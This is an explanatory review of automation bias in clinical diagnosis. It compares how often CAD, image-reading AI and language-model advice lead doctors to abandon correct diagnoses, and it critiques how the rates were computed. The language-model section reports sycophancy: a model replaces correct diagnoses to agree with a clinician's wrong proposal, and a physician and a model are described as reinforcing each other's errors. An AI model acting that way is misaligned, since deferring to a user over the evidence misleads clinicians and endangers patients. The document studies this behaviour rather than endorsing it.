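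In a British trial by Taylor and colleagues, 50 professionals (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians) read 180 cases, 60 of which were cancers, with and without the software, at least a week apart. They were told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the prompts. On average, the software made no significant difference to the share of cancers they recalled for further tests or the share of healthy women they correctly did not recall.

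Changes in opposite directions can average out to zero. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) reanalysed the trial's data in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* and found that readers had made different decisions on the same case in about 28% of pairs. Some of this was ordinary inconsistency, as experts often disagree with their own earlier readings. But when readers had been unsure about a healthy woman's films without the software, they tended to come closer to the right decision with it, possibly because the absence of a mark reassured them.

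That reassurance would be dangerous if the software had missed a cancer. The trial contained only about 16 such cases, so Alberdi and colleagues assembled a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers. The software had failed on 20 of the cancers, placing no marks on nine and marking only the wrong areas on 11. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the set with the software's output. They recalled 52% of the cancers, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without the software, to check whether the cases were too hard. The table gives the share of correct decisions in each group.

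| Type of case | Number of cases | Readers with CAD | Readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The cases were hard. Experienced readers re-examined the films knowing where each cancer was, and based on their judgments the researchers classed six cancers as probably undetectable. With those six excluded, readers with CAD still recalled fewer cancers than readers without it. They recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, against 54%, and 55% of the cancers with misplaced marks, against 67%.

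The two groups contained different readers, whom the researchers could not assign at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The group with CAD also did nine percentage points worse on correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped, and better on healthy women. Those readers may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone, which would produce both differences. If that reluctance accounts for nine points of every gap, missing marks explain about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers, and misplaced marks explain about four of the 13 points on cancers marked in the wrong place. The evidence for an effect is therefore stronger for missing marks than for misplaced ones.

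Readers had some reason to trust an unmarked film. In each 60-case set of the original trial, only one or two cancers had no marks, compared with six to 11 healthy cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. The researchers had kept the sets similar in other ways so that readers would not notice the difference, and this seems to have worked. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards, and four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five thought its marks were more useful than in the original trial.

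A missing mark can lead to a missed cancer in two ways. The reader may stop searching too early and never see the abnormality, which is an omission error but not a reversal. Or the reader may see it, suspect cancer, and then decide it must be harmless because the software did not mark it, which reverses a correct diagnosis. Alberdi and colleagues thought both probably happened, but they recorded only the final decision.

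Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) make a stronger claim about the early evidence in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, writing that incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers they had "read correctly unaided". Alberdi and colleagues' comparison of two groups cannot establish this, because no reader saw the new films both with and without prompts.

The original trial is more useful here, since all 50 readers saw all the cases with and without CAD. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, used it to ask which readers the software had helped and which it had harmed. They defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They measured each reader's skill, also without CAD, as:

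skill = share of cancers recalled − share of healthy women recalled

A reader who recalled people at random would score 0, and a perfect reader would score 1. The readers scored from 0.37 to 0.76. The researchers then fitted two statistical models, one for readings with CAD and one for readings without, to estimate how likely a reader of a given skill was to recall a cancer of a given difficulty. The difference between the two estimates was the effect of CAD.

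CAD raised the recall rate by 1.6 percentage points when the 44 less skilled readers assessed the 45 easier cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points when the six most skilled readers assessed the 15 harder ones. Without CAD, those six readers had recalled 40% of the harder cancers and the others 29%, so the best readers lost their advantage when they used CAD. The improvement amounts to about 32 more correct decisions out of nearly 2,000, and the decline to about 13 fewer out of 89.

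The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones, where readers most needed help.

The size of the decline is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.4 to 25.7 points. The researchers chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing where the software appeared to help or harm. They also picked the six best readers by their scores without CAD, and people selected for an unusually good result tend to do less well the next time, with or without a computer. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this selection had little influence, because readers' skill scores were only weakly related to the share of cancers they recalled. But the six recalled more of the harder cancers than the other readers, so the selection could still account for part of the drop. The researchers found no significant effect when they analyzed the correctly marked cancers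 and the incorrectly marked ones separately. The analysis supports the idea that CAD harmed some decisions while helping others, but it does not prove that wrong marks caused the harm.

Even so, it conflicts with the assurance in ImageChecker's 1998 labelling that using the product as directed did not increase the potential for missed lesions.

Researchers also found lower accuracy with CAD in routine screening. Roy and colleagues report that Fenton and colleagues compared mammography with and without CAD on a population scale. The area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer case is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without. This comparison covers overall accuracy, so it includes healthy women whom readers may have recalled because of the software's many false marks.

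Goddard describes one early study, by Moberg in 2001, in which false marks did not mislead readers. The software's false alarms mostly fell in different places from those human readers tended to raise, so readers easily dismissed them. A system's mistakes are probably more persuasive when they resemble mistakes a person might make.

### Skin lesions

In *Do physicians value decision support?*, Dreiseitl and Binder (2005) tested how dermatologists respond when a system contradicts them. They asked 52 volunteers to rate how malignant each of 25 skin lesions looked and to say whether they would cut it out. The dermatologists then saw the system's rating and recommendation, and could revise their own.

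The dermatologists changed their diagnosis 24% of the time when the system disagreed with them. They were less likely to follow its recommendation if they had been confident in their initial diagnosis, and those with more experience were slightly less likely to change their minds.

The 24% includes switches in both directions. If the system was usually right when they disagreed, most of the changes were improvements.

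The dermatologists were about as willing to follow advice to leave a lesion alone as advice to remove it. Removing a harmless mole leaves a scar, but leaving a melanoma can kill the patient. A reversal rate that combines the two errors is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the system does.

### What the 2011 review counted

The two most familiar figures from this period come from *Automation bias*, a systematic review that Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published online in June 2011. Goddard's thesis reports the review in full. The search found 13,821 papers, of which 74 met the criteria. Only 30 of these concerned health care, including 14 about CAD, and another 26 concerned aviation.

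Most of the 74 studies found that people performed better overall with computer support, but very few were designed to measure what happens when the support is wrong. The review's range of 6% to 11% for negative consultations comes from four studies, and its 26% increase in wrong decisions comes from four other studies.

The first four studies recorded people's answers before and after they used a computer. Friedman and colleagues found negative consultations in 6% of cases and Berner and colleagues in 8%. Both studies tested diagnosis programs, and both used QMR. The other two, by Westbrook in 2005 and McKibbon in 2006, found 7% and 11%. McKibbon's physicians answered clinical questions using electronic information sources they chose themselves, which is closer to looking something up than to receiving a program's advice about a particular patient. Goddard describes Westbrook's study as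 similar. The highest figure, 11%, therefore doesn't come from a clinical decision support system in the usual sense.

Westbrook's study also shows that a rate per case means little without the starting accuracy. Clinicians' answers improved from 29% to 50% correct, and 7% of all answers went from right to wrong. Since only 29% had been right at first, the clinicians lost about a quarter of their correct answers. Friedman and colleagues' participants lost 15% of theirs, although the two studies' rates per case differ by only one percentage point.

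The 26% figure comes from trials that compared a group that received the wrong advice with a separate group that did not. The table lists the results that Goddard combined.

| Trial | Wrong decisions with wrong advice | Wrong decisions in the comparison group | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson and colleagues, ECGs | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 |
| Tsai and colleagues, ECGs | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 |
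| Southern and Arnsten, one ECG | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 |
| Sowan, drug orders | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 |

The last ratio is a weighted average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.44. Wrong advice raised the rate of wrong decisions from 42% to 54%, or about 12 more wrong decisions in every 100.

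These figures also give a rough estimate of how often clinicians gave up a right answer. Without the advice, about 58 of every 100 decisions would have been right. If wrong advice turned 12 of those into errors, it reversed about a fifth of them. The real share could be higher, as in any comparison of separate groups. This estimate is well above the 6% to 11% range, mainly because that range is a rate per case.

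The 834 decisions in the pooled trials came from far fewer people. Hillson and colleagues' 40 doctors made 120 of them, and Tsai and colleagues' 30 made 360. Southern and Arnsten's 105 residents account for 210, evidently because the pooled figures count both each resident's ECG interpretation and their treatment recommendation. Decisions by the same person are not independent evidence, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow.

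Sowan's 2006 study is also a poor match for the rest. It tested whether nurses could spot mistakes in orders for children's drug infusions, rather than make diagnoses. One group checked orders from a computer system, and the comparison group did the same kind of task with handwritten orders. On its own, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

The choice of trials may have inflated the result too. Goddard combined four trials because their methods were similar, and describes them as papers that found lower accuracy when the advice was wrong. If similar studies that found no such effect were left out, the average is too high. Leaving out unpublished studies could also raise the average, and Goddard notes that four trials are too few to test for that.

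A separate weakness of the range for negative consultations is that none of the four studies had a control group for the changes. Most were designed to measure how much a computer helped and reported the reversals in passing. The review's search ended in January 2010, so neither figure includes studies of large language models or the image-reading AI that hospitals have adopted since.

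## How often does image-reading AI reverse correct diagnoses?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that did most to draw attention to over-reliance on newer image-reading AI. Twenty-seven radiologists graded mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with help from a supposed AI system. The system was simulated, and 12 of its 40 suggestions in the main set were wrong. The experience figures in the table come from *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, a Diagnostic Imaging news article about the experiment.

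| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct grades with right advice | Correct grades with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

### Why the mammography gap is not a reversal rate

The radiologists never graded the mammograms without advice, a limitation that the researchers acknowledged. The 60-point gap in the first row therefore combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. It doesn't show that wrong advice made inexperienced radiologists abandon 60% of their correct answers.

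If the inexperienced radiologists would have graded half of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points, a loss of 60% of their correct answers, and right advice raised it by the same amount. If they would have graded only 30% correctly, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 10 points, a loss of a third of their correct answers. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the other 28.

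Correct advice appears to have helped a lot. With it, radiologists with five months of experience scored almost as well as those with more than ten years, which would be surprising if the beginners had relied mainly on their own judgement.

Some later summaries overlook this. *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), a conference poster, describes the inexperienced group's accuracy as "dropping from 79.7% to 19.8%" and reports an odds ratio of 15.57. That ratio compares wrong advice with right advice, and it would almost certainly be smaller if the comparison were with no advice.

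RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) explains that the BI-RADS category helps doctors decide what to do next. A wrong category is therefore not quite the same as a wrong diagnosis. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, and such errors tend to cause unnecessary tests rather than missed cancers.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues supplied the missing comparison in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms without AI and then read them again with it six weeks later. The AI was a commercial product whose errors were real, not simulated. The 60 cases included 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it had marked. A July 2026 radiology news report, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions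 influence reader performance on mammography*, gives the main results.

The readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. If these medians are close to the averages, readers using AI missed about 45% of the cancers they had found on their own. These losses amount to about 7% of all readings in the test.

Readers did better with the AI even when it wrongly marked healthy women's mammograms. The median share of these 14 women whom readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. One reason may be that the software marked any area with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. On one healthy woman's mammogram, it placed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers flagged something on that mammogram without AI, but only two did with it. The researchers counted the marks as false positives, although a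 score of 35 could reasonably have reassured a reader who had suspected cancer.

Both changes could also have occurred because the readers became more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, as may have happened in Alberdi and colleagues' earlier study. A general reluctance would also have lowered the readers' sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI had marked correctly, so that figure would help to distinguish between these explanations.

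Eye tracking showed slightly less visual attention to the missed cancers with AI. Readers made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and each lasted an average of 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences seem too small to explain much of a 32-point fall, so readers may have looked at many of the cancers and decided they were harmless. But averages can't establish this, because a reader could scan the image at a normal pace and never look at the cancer.

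### How average accuracy can improve while reversals outnumber corrections

In the tumour-cell experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 experts each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The researchers scored the estimates against a threshold of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing, a genetic test that helps doctors choose a cancer treatment. If a pathologist overestimates and sends a sample with too few tumour cells, the test may miss a mutation.

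Across 560 assessments with the AI, the experts made 38 negative consultations (6.8%) and 29 positive ones (5.2%). By this measure, the advice did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' average error, the distance between their estimate and the true percentage, fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they worked without a time limit.

These results are compatible because average error depends on how far each estimate moves, while the count of consultations depends only on whether it crosses 25%. Suppose a pathologist estimates 70% for a sample that is really 40% tumour cells, and the AI's advice brings the estimate down to 50%. The error falls from 30 points to 10, but the count doesn't change because both estimates are on the correct side of 25%. On a second sample, which is really 22% tumour cells, the AI moves the pathologist from 24% to 27%. The error rises only from 2 points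 to 5, but the estimate is now on the wrong side of 25%, so this counts as a negative consultation. Average error over the two samples falls from 16 points to 7.5, although the only consultation counted is negative.

In the 38 actual negative consultations, the experts' final estimates were wrong by an average of 23.6 points, about twice their usual error with the AI, so not all of these cases were near misses like the example above. Ordinary variation between two readings probably explains some of them, but it is less likely to explain an error that large.

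The researchers also tested time pressure by giving the experts a ten-second countdown on half the images. Negative consultations occurred in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent.

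The evidence for greater severity is weak. The errors varied so much that a gap of eight points between two groups of 19 could easily be chance, and the counts are too small to rule out a moderate difference in frequency. The result from all of the assessments is more reliable. The experts' average reliance on the AI, measured from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its estimate), rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. However, a countdown on each image poorly reproduces a pathologist's working day, in which the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting.

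Calculating the rate of reversals per opportunity requires the number of assessments in which the expert was initially right and the AI was on the wrong side of 25%. The published results do not include this number, but they suggest a rough lower limit for the rate. The AI's cell detections were highly accurate on about half of the images. If the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for no more than ten of the 20 images, the 28 experts had at most 280 opportunities, and the 38 reversals were at least 14% of them. If it was on the wrong side for five images, the rate was at least 27%.

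### A system that was rarely wrong

The trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* allows a much more exact calculation. Four senior and four junior pathologists judged whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there, whether tissue examined during an operation was cancerous, which type of lung cancer a patient had, and which organ a tumour had started in.

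The AI, PulmoFoundation, was right in 97.7% of cases. The eight pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% without it to 91.7% with it, and each of them improved. The trial's published counts are enough to work out how many of its 5,264 pairs of readings fall into each of the eight reliance patterns.

| Unaided diagnosis | AI's prediction | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4,327 | 20 |
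| Right | Wrong | 22 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 473 | 324 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 82 |

When using the AI, the pathologists corrected 477 wrong diagnoses, and the AI's prediction was right in 473 of those cases. They reversed 12 correct diagnoses by adopting the AI's error, which is 0.2% of all cases. But the AI contradicted a correct unaided diagnosis only 34 times, so the pathologists adopted its error in 35% of those cases.

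That is almost the same as the estimate of about a third for the GPs in Goddard's prescribing experiment, so the pathologists were hardly better at resisting wrong advice. The GPs' rate per case was more than 20 times higher because the pathologists received very little wrong advice when they were right.

Opportunities for the AI to reverse a correct diagnosis were even rarer than its overall error rate of 2.3% suggests. Without help, the pathologists were right in only 34 of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong (28%), far below their usual 83%. Among the readings they got right without help, the AI was wrong less than 1% of the time.

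The 120 readings can also give a misleadingly high figure for over-reliance. The pathologists' final diagnosis matched the AI's error in 93 of them (77.5%), but in 81 of those 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* includes a similar figure, with readers following the AI in 70% of the cases where it had missed an abnormality, but some of those readers would have missed the abnormality anyway.

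The 35% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 34 readings. Even if they were all independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 52%. The true uncertainty is greater because the readings came from eight pathologists and at most 15 different cases. The pathologists adopted the AI's error in four of six readings when classifying lung cancers and in none of three when judging tissue during an operation, but those are too few readings to show much about either task.

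The 12 cases in which a pathologist was right without the AI and wrong with it may not all be reversals. The trial randomised the order of the readings, so half of the pathologists worked with the AI first and made their unaided diagnoses four weeks later. They had no unaided diagnosis to reverse when they used the AI. Chance variation could have produced a few of the 12 cases. Pathologists were also right without the AI and wrong with it in 20 cases where its prediction was correct, and the advice is unlikely to have caused those errors.

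The pathologists seemed to distinguish good advice from bad to some extent. When they were wrong unaided and the AI was right, they ended up with the right diagnosis in 473 of 797 cases (59%), whereas they adopted an error in 35% of the cases where they could have. They stayed wrong in the other 324 cases, so under-reliance reduced their accuracy far more than reversals did.

Both the benefit and the harm came mostly from harder cases. The researchers divided the cases into thirds according to how well the eight pathologists had done without AI. In the hardest third, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 80.1%, with 356 corrections and 12 losses of any kind. In the easiest third, where the AI made no errors, there were seven corrections and nine losses, and accuracy went from 99.2% to 99.1%.

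This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of AI in the hardest third of cases. Some cases were in that group because several pathologists happened to read them badly without AI, and those pathologists would have tended to do better on another attempt even without it.

The low rate per case depends on the AI remaining this accurate. When the researchers tested the system on surgical samples from two other hospitals, it was worse at distinguishing primary from metastatic tumours: the area under the curve was 0.09 lower at one and 0.12 lower at the other. If the AI had contradicted correct diagnoses ten times as often and the pathologists had responded in the same way, the rate per case would have been about 2.3%.

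### A system that was often wrong

The AI in Rainey and colleagues' study of decision switching was much less reliable, and was correct on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. The researchers asked 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers to each check three arm or hand examinations for any abnormality, such as a fracture. The table shows their average accuracy before any advice and after all of it.

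| Group | AI's diagnosis | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Right | 44.3% | 57.3% | +13.0 points |
| Students | Wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 points |
| Qualified radiographers | Right | 50.5% | 65.2% | +14.7 points |
| Qualified radiographers | Wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 points |

Wrong advice lowered the students' accuracy by more than twice as many points as it lowered the qualified radiographers'. Relative to starting accuracy, the drop was about 16% for the students and about 6% for the radiographers. The students also reported changing their minds more often after seeing the AI's diagnosis, in 32.7% of responses, compared with 19.3% for the radiographers.

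These losses are net changes, so they can hide reversals. Participants also saw all the images again before the final question. A second look may have improved their answers, which would make wrong advice appear less harmful, and right advice more helpful, than it was.

The difference between students and radiographers is less certain than the published percentages make it appear. The starting figures count one answer per image, while the final figures count one per examination, which usually had several images. The percentages also average across examinations read by different numbers of people. In the raw counts, students went from 81 correct answers out of 146 to 26 out of 53, a fall of 6.4 percentage points, and radiographers went from 66 out of 109 to 22 out of 39, a fall of 4.1 points. With so few final answers, a two-point difference between the groups is not meaningful.

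Participants in this study were more accurate at first on the examinations the AI got wrong than on those it got right. In the lung trial, the reverse was true. When an AI makes mistakes on cases that people find easy, it has more correct diagnoses to overturn, but people may also be more confident on those cases and harder to mislead. Many participants in this study were also working in poor conditions, since it took place online during the pandemic and 40 of the 94 used a mobile phone.

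Even when the AI's diagnosis was right, the heatmap that participants saw first lowered the students' accuracy from 44.3% to 40.8%. On examinations with an abnormality, the heatmap lowered accuracy across all participants from about 66% to 58%, and the AI's stated diagnosis then raised it to 72%. A heatmap can draw attention to the wrong part of an image or leave the user unsure what the AI has concluded.

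### Why the rates differ

The table below uses common denominators for these studies as far as their results allow. It also includes *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI placed false marks on half of the scans. Figures labelled "net" subtract any improvements that occurred despite wrong advice, so the true number of reversals may be higher.

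| Study | Advice that was wrong | Reversals per case | Reversals per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 30% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Taib and colleagues, mammograms | 47% | About 7% net, missed cancers only | About 45% net, missed cancers only |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | 50% | 9% net | 29% net |
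| *Stuck on Suggestions*, tumour cells | Unknown | 6.8% | Probably at least 14% |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 2.3% | 0.2% | 35% |
| Rainey and colleagues, students | 43% | About 4% net | About 16% net |
| Rainey and colleagues, qualified radiographers | 43% | About 2% net | About 6% net |

The rates per case differ about 40-fold, and the accuracy of the advice explains much of the difference. The lung trial has by far the lowest rate because its AI was wrong in only 2.3% of readings. In the other studies where the figure is known, between 30% and 50% of the advice was wrong. A hospital with an accurate system would therefore see far fewer new errors than those studies found, but more than the lung trial found if the system performed worse on the hospital's patients.

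The rates per opportunity differ less, and none is close to zero. When wrong advice contradicts a correct reading, clinicians in most of these settings plausibly reverse that reading between a sixth and a half of the time. The qualified radiographers' 6% is lower, but it is a net figure from a small sample, and they had come to trust the AI less.

Both rates per opportunity come from difficult cases, so they are likely to be too high for routine cases with obvious answers. In the lung trial, the AI's errors were concentrated in cases that the pathologists themselves usually got wrong, so a correct diagnosis in one of those cases may have been hesitant. In Taib and colleagues' mammogram test, readers working without AI cleared only 21% of the healthy women whom the AI had marked.

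Experience seems to help, but it is not a reliable safeguard. The clearest evidence that it helps comes from the brain scans with false marks. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as entirely unremarkable without AI, but only seven with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. However, each group appears to have had only three readers, and a reader who moved one step up the scale from "unremarkable" had not necessarily diagnosed an aneurysm.

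In the tumour-cell experiment, experts with more years in practice also gave the AI's estimates less weight. That protects them when the AI is wrong, but makes them slower to benefit when it is right. Taib and colleagues' readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still found far fewer of the cancers the AI missed when they used it. Experience may protect people better against a false mark than a missing one, because a missing mark gives them nothing to examine and reject.

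The results also depend on what the researchers recorded. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation, radiology residents sometimes received a wrong AI estimate of a patient's cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they received a wrong estimate but chose the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's care plan to match the AI's error. Counting only reversed categories would leave out these cases, just as counting only changed diagnoses left out most of the harm in Southern and Arnsten's ECG trial.

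None of the studies in the table compared wrong advice from an AI with wrong advice from a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* offers some evidence, because its second readers saw a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the human readers. Some of the reversals in the other studies may therefore reflect how people respond to any confident second opinion, rather than special deference to computers.

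## Do language models mislead physicians in the same way?

Mammogram software marks a suspicious spot and an ECG machine prints a label, but a large language model can also give reasons for its diagnosis, list alternatives and answer questions. This gives physicians more to check, which could help them catch a wrong diagnosis, but the added explanation could also make it more convincing.

### Arguments, lists and questions

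In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared written explanations with heatmaps on the image. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with an AI suggestion that was right 70% of the time. Depending on the image, they saw the suggestion alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The same image classifier supplied every suggestion.

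Written explanations led to significant over-reliance, and adding a heatmap reduced it. Wrong suggestions were especially misleading when the explanation was mostly accurate. For example, a text might correctly describe a hazy area at the base of a lung but attribute it to pneumonia when the cause is a partial collapse of the lung. A reader who checks the description against the image will find that it matches, even though the diagnosis is wrong.

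*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how seeing a language model's reasoning affected the accuracy of 257 medical students in China. The students answered 15 prescribing questions with advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time. Half saw only its recommendation, and the other half also saw its reasoning. Seeing the reasoning raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. Because the advice was usually right, accuracy rose by 3.3 points overall.

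These two experiments address the worry in *Augmentation or erosion?* that fluent prose makes automation bias worse, but both compared an explanation with no explanation. A stricter test would keep the explanation's content the same and vary only how fluent and assured it sounded.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found that the form of the advice also mattered. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output, including its mistakes, in one of three formats.

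| Format of the advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | +5.0 points, not significant |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first on the list | 63–80% | +2.5 points, not significant |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | +12.2 points |

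Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of other diseases. But GPT-4 made seven errors in the list format and four in the step-by-step format, so the radiologists did not face the same errors in both. In the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. The radiologists also did not give a diagnosis before seeing GPT-4's, and some may have reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own.

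Step-by-step reasoning did not make these radiologists more likely to follow errors, whereas explanations misled the students in Khanna and colleagues' study. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, so they may have been better able to spot a faulty step.

A physician who doubts a language model's answer can also ask it to reconsider, but its reply may depend on what the physician has already told it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. Adding an expert's reasoning raised the rate at which the models included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because they repeated what the expert had written. Misleading reasoning lowered that rate by an average of 5.4 points.

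Models can reverse their own correct diagnoses. *ROUNDS* (2026) gave seven models a full set of clinical evidence and then proposed a wrong diagnosis. When the proposal was attributed to a clinician, GPT-5-mini replaced 116 correct answers with wrong ones, and 88% of the replacements matched the proposal. When the same proposal was attributed to a layperson, the model made 15 such changes.

The model may therefore seem to confirm a physician's wrong idea. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes a possible loop in which the physician and the model reinforce each other's errors. Sycophancy would mainly reduce positive consultations, because the model would correct fewer mistakes. It could also reduce negative consultations, since a physician who is right may steer the model towards the right answer, as Berner and colleagues' residents apparently did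 with QMR.

### The trial with planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested how physicians respond to wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources.

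One group of 22 physicians received the six recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers planted errors in three of them. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones a trained doctor should be able to identify.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
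|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6) |

The two results overlap. The reasoning score gave credit for three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the most likely diagnosis, and the next steps. Under the registered rules, the best choice of most likely diagnosis earned 18 points, while each other item earned at most one. An earlier plan, in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave that choice only two points. Because of the heavier weighting, a wrong top diagnosis also lowers the reasoning score, so the 14.0-point fall is not independent evidence of harm.

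The scores can be read as approximate shares of correct diagnoses, even though a reasonable but less accurate top diagnosis earned half marks. In the group with planted errors, scores averaged 76.1% with a standard deviation of 42.5 points, almost exactly what one would expect if nearly every answer had scored either zero or full marks. This suggests that the 18.3 points do not reflect many answers slipping to half marks.

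If everyone finished all six cases, each group made 132 diagnoses. About 119 were correct in the group given unaltered advice, and about 100 in the group given advice with planted errors. If the whole difference came from the 66 cases in which physicians were offered wrong advice, there were about 19 fewer correct diagnoses in those cases, or 29% of them. The statistically adjusted difference would imply about 37%.

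The loss was probably greater among physicians who read the advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, and its recommendations could not have misled the rest.

However, the physicians never recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so these losses do not measure how many correct diagnoses were reversed. Moreover, the comparison group received good advice, so the gap is ambiguous in the same way as the gap in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment.

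The physicians in this trial could still be misled by a language model after 20 hours of training. Every participant received the training, so the trial doesn't show whether it helped.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but this matters less here than it would in a test of its accuracy, because the researchers chose where to put the errors and measured how physicians responded to them. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes of its own, but a physician could still find a well-written wrong answer convincing.

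### Would wrong advice from a colleague do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in response to the trial that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. If physicians had received the same errors from a textbook or a senior colleague, their scores might have fallen just as far. The trial did not test this, so although it is good evidence of over-reliance, it is weak evidence that physicians defer to computers more than to other sources.

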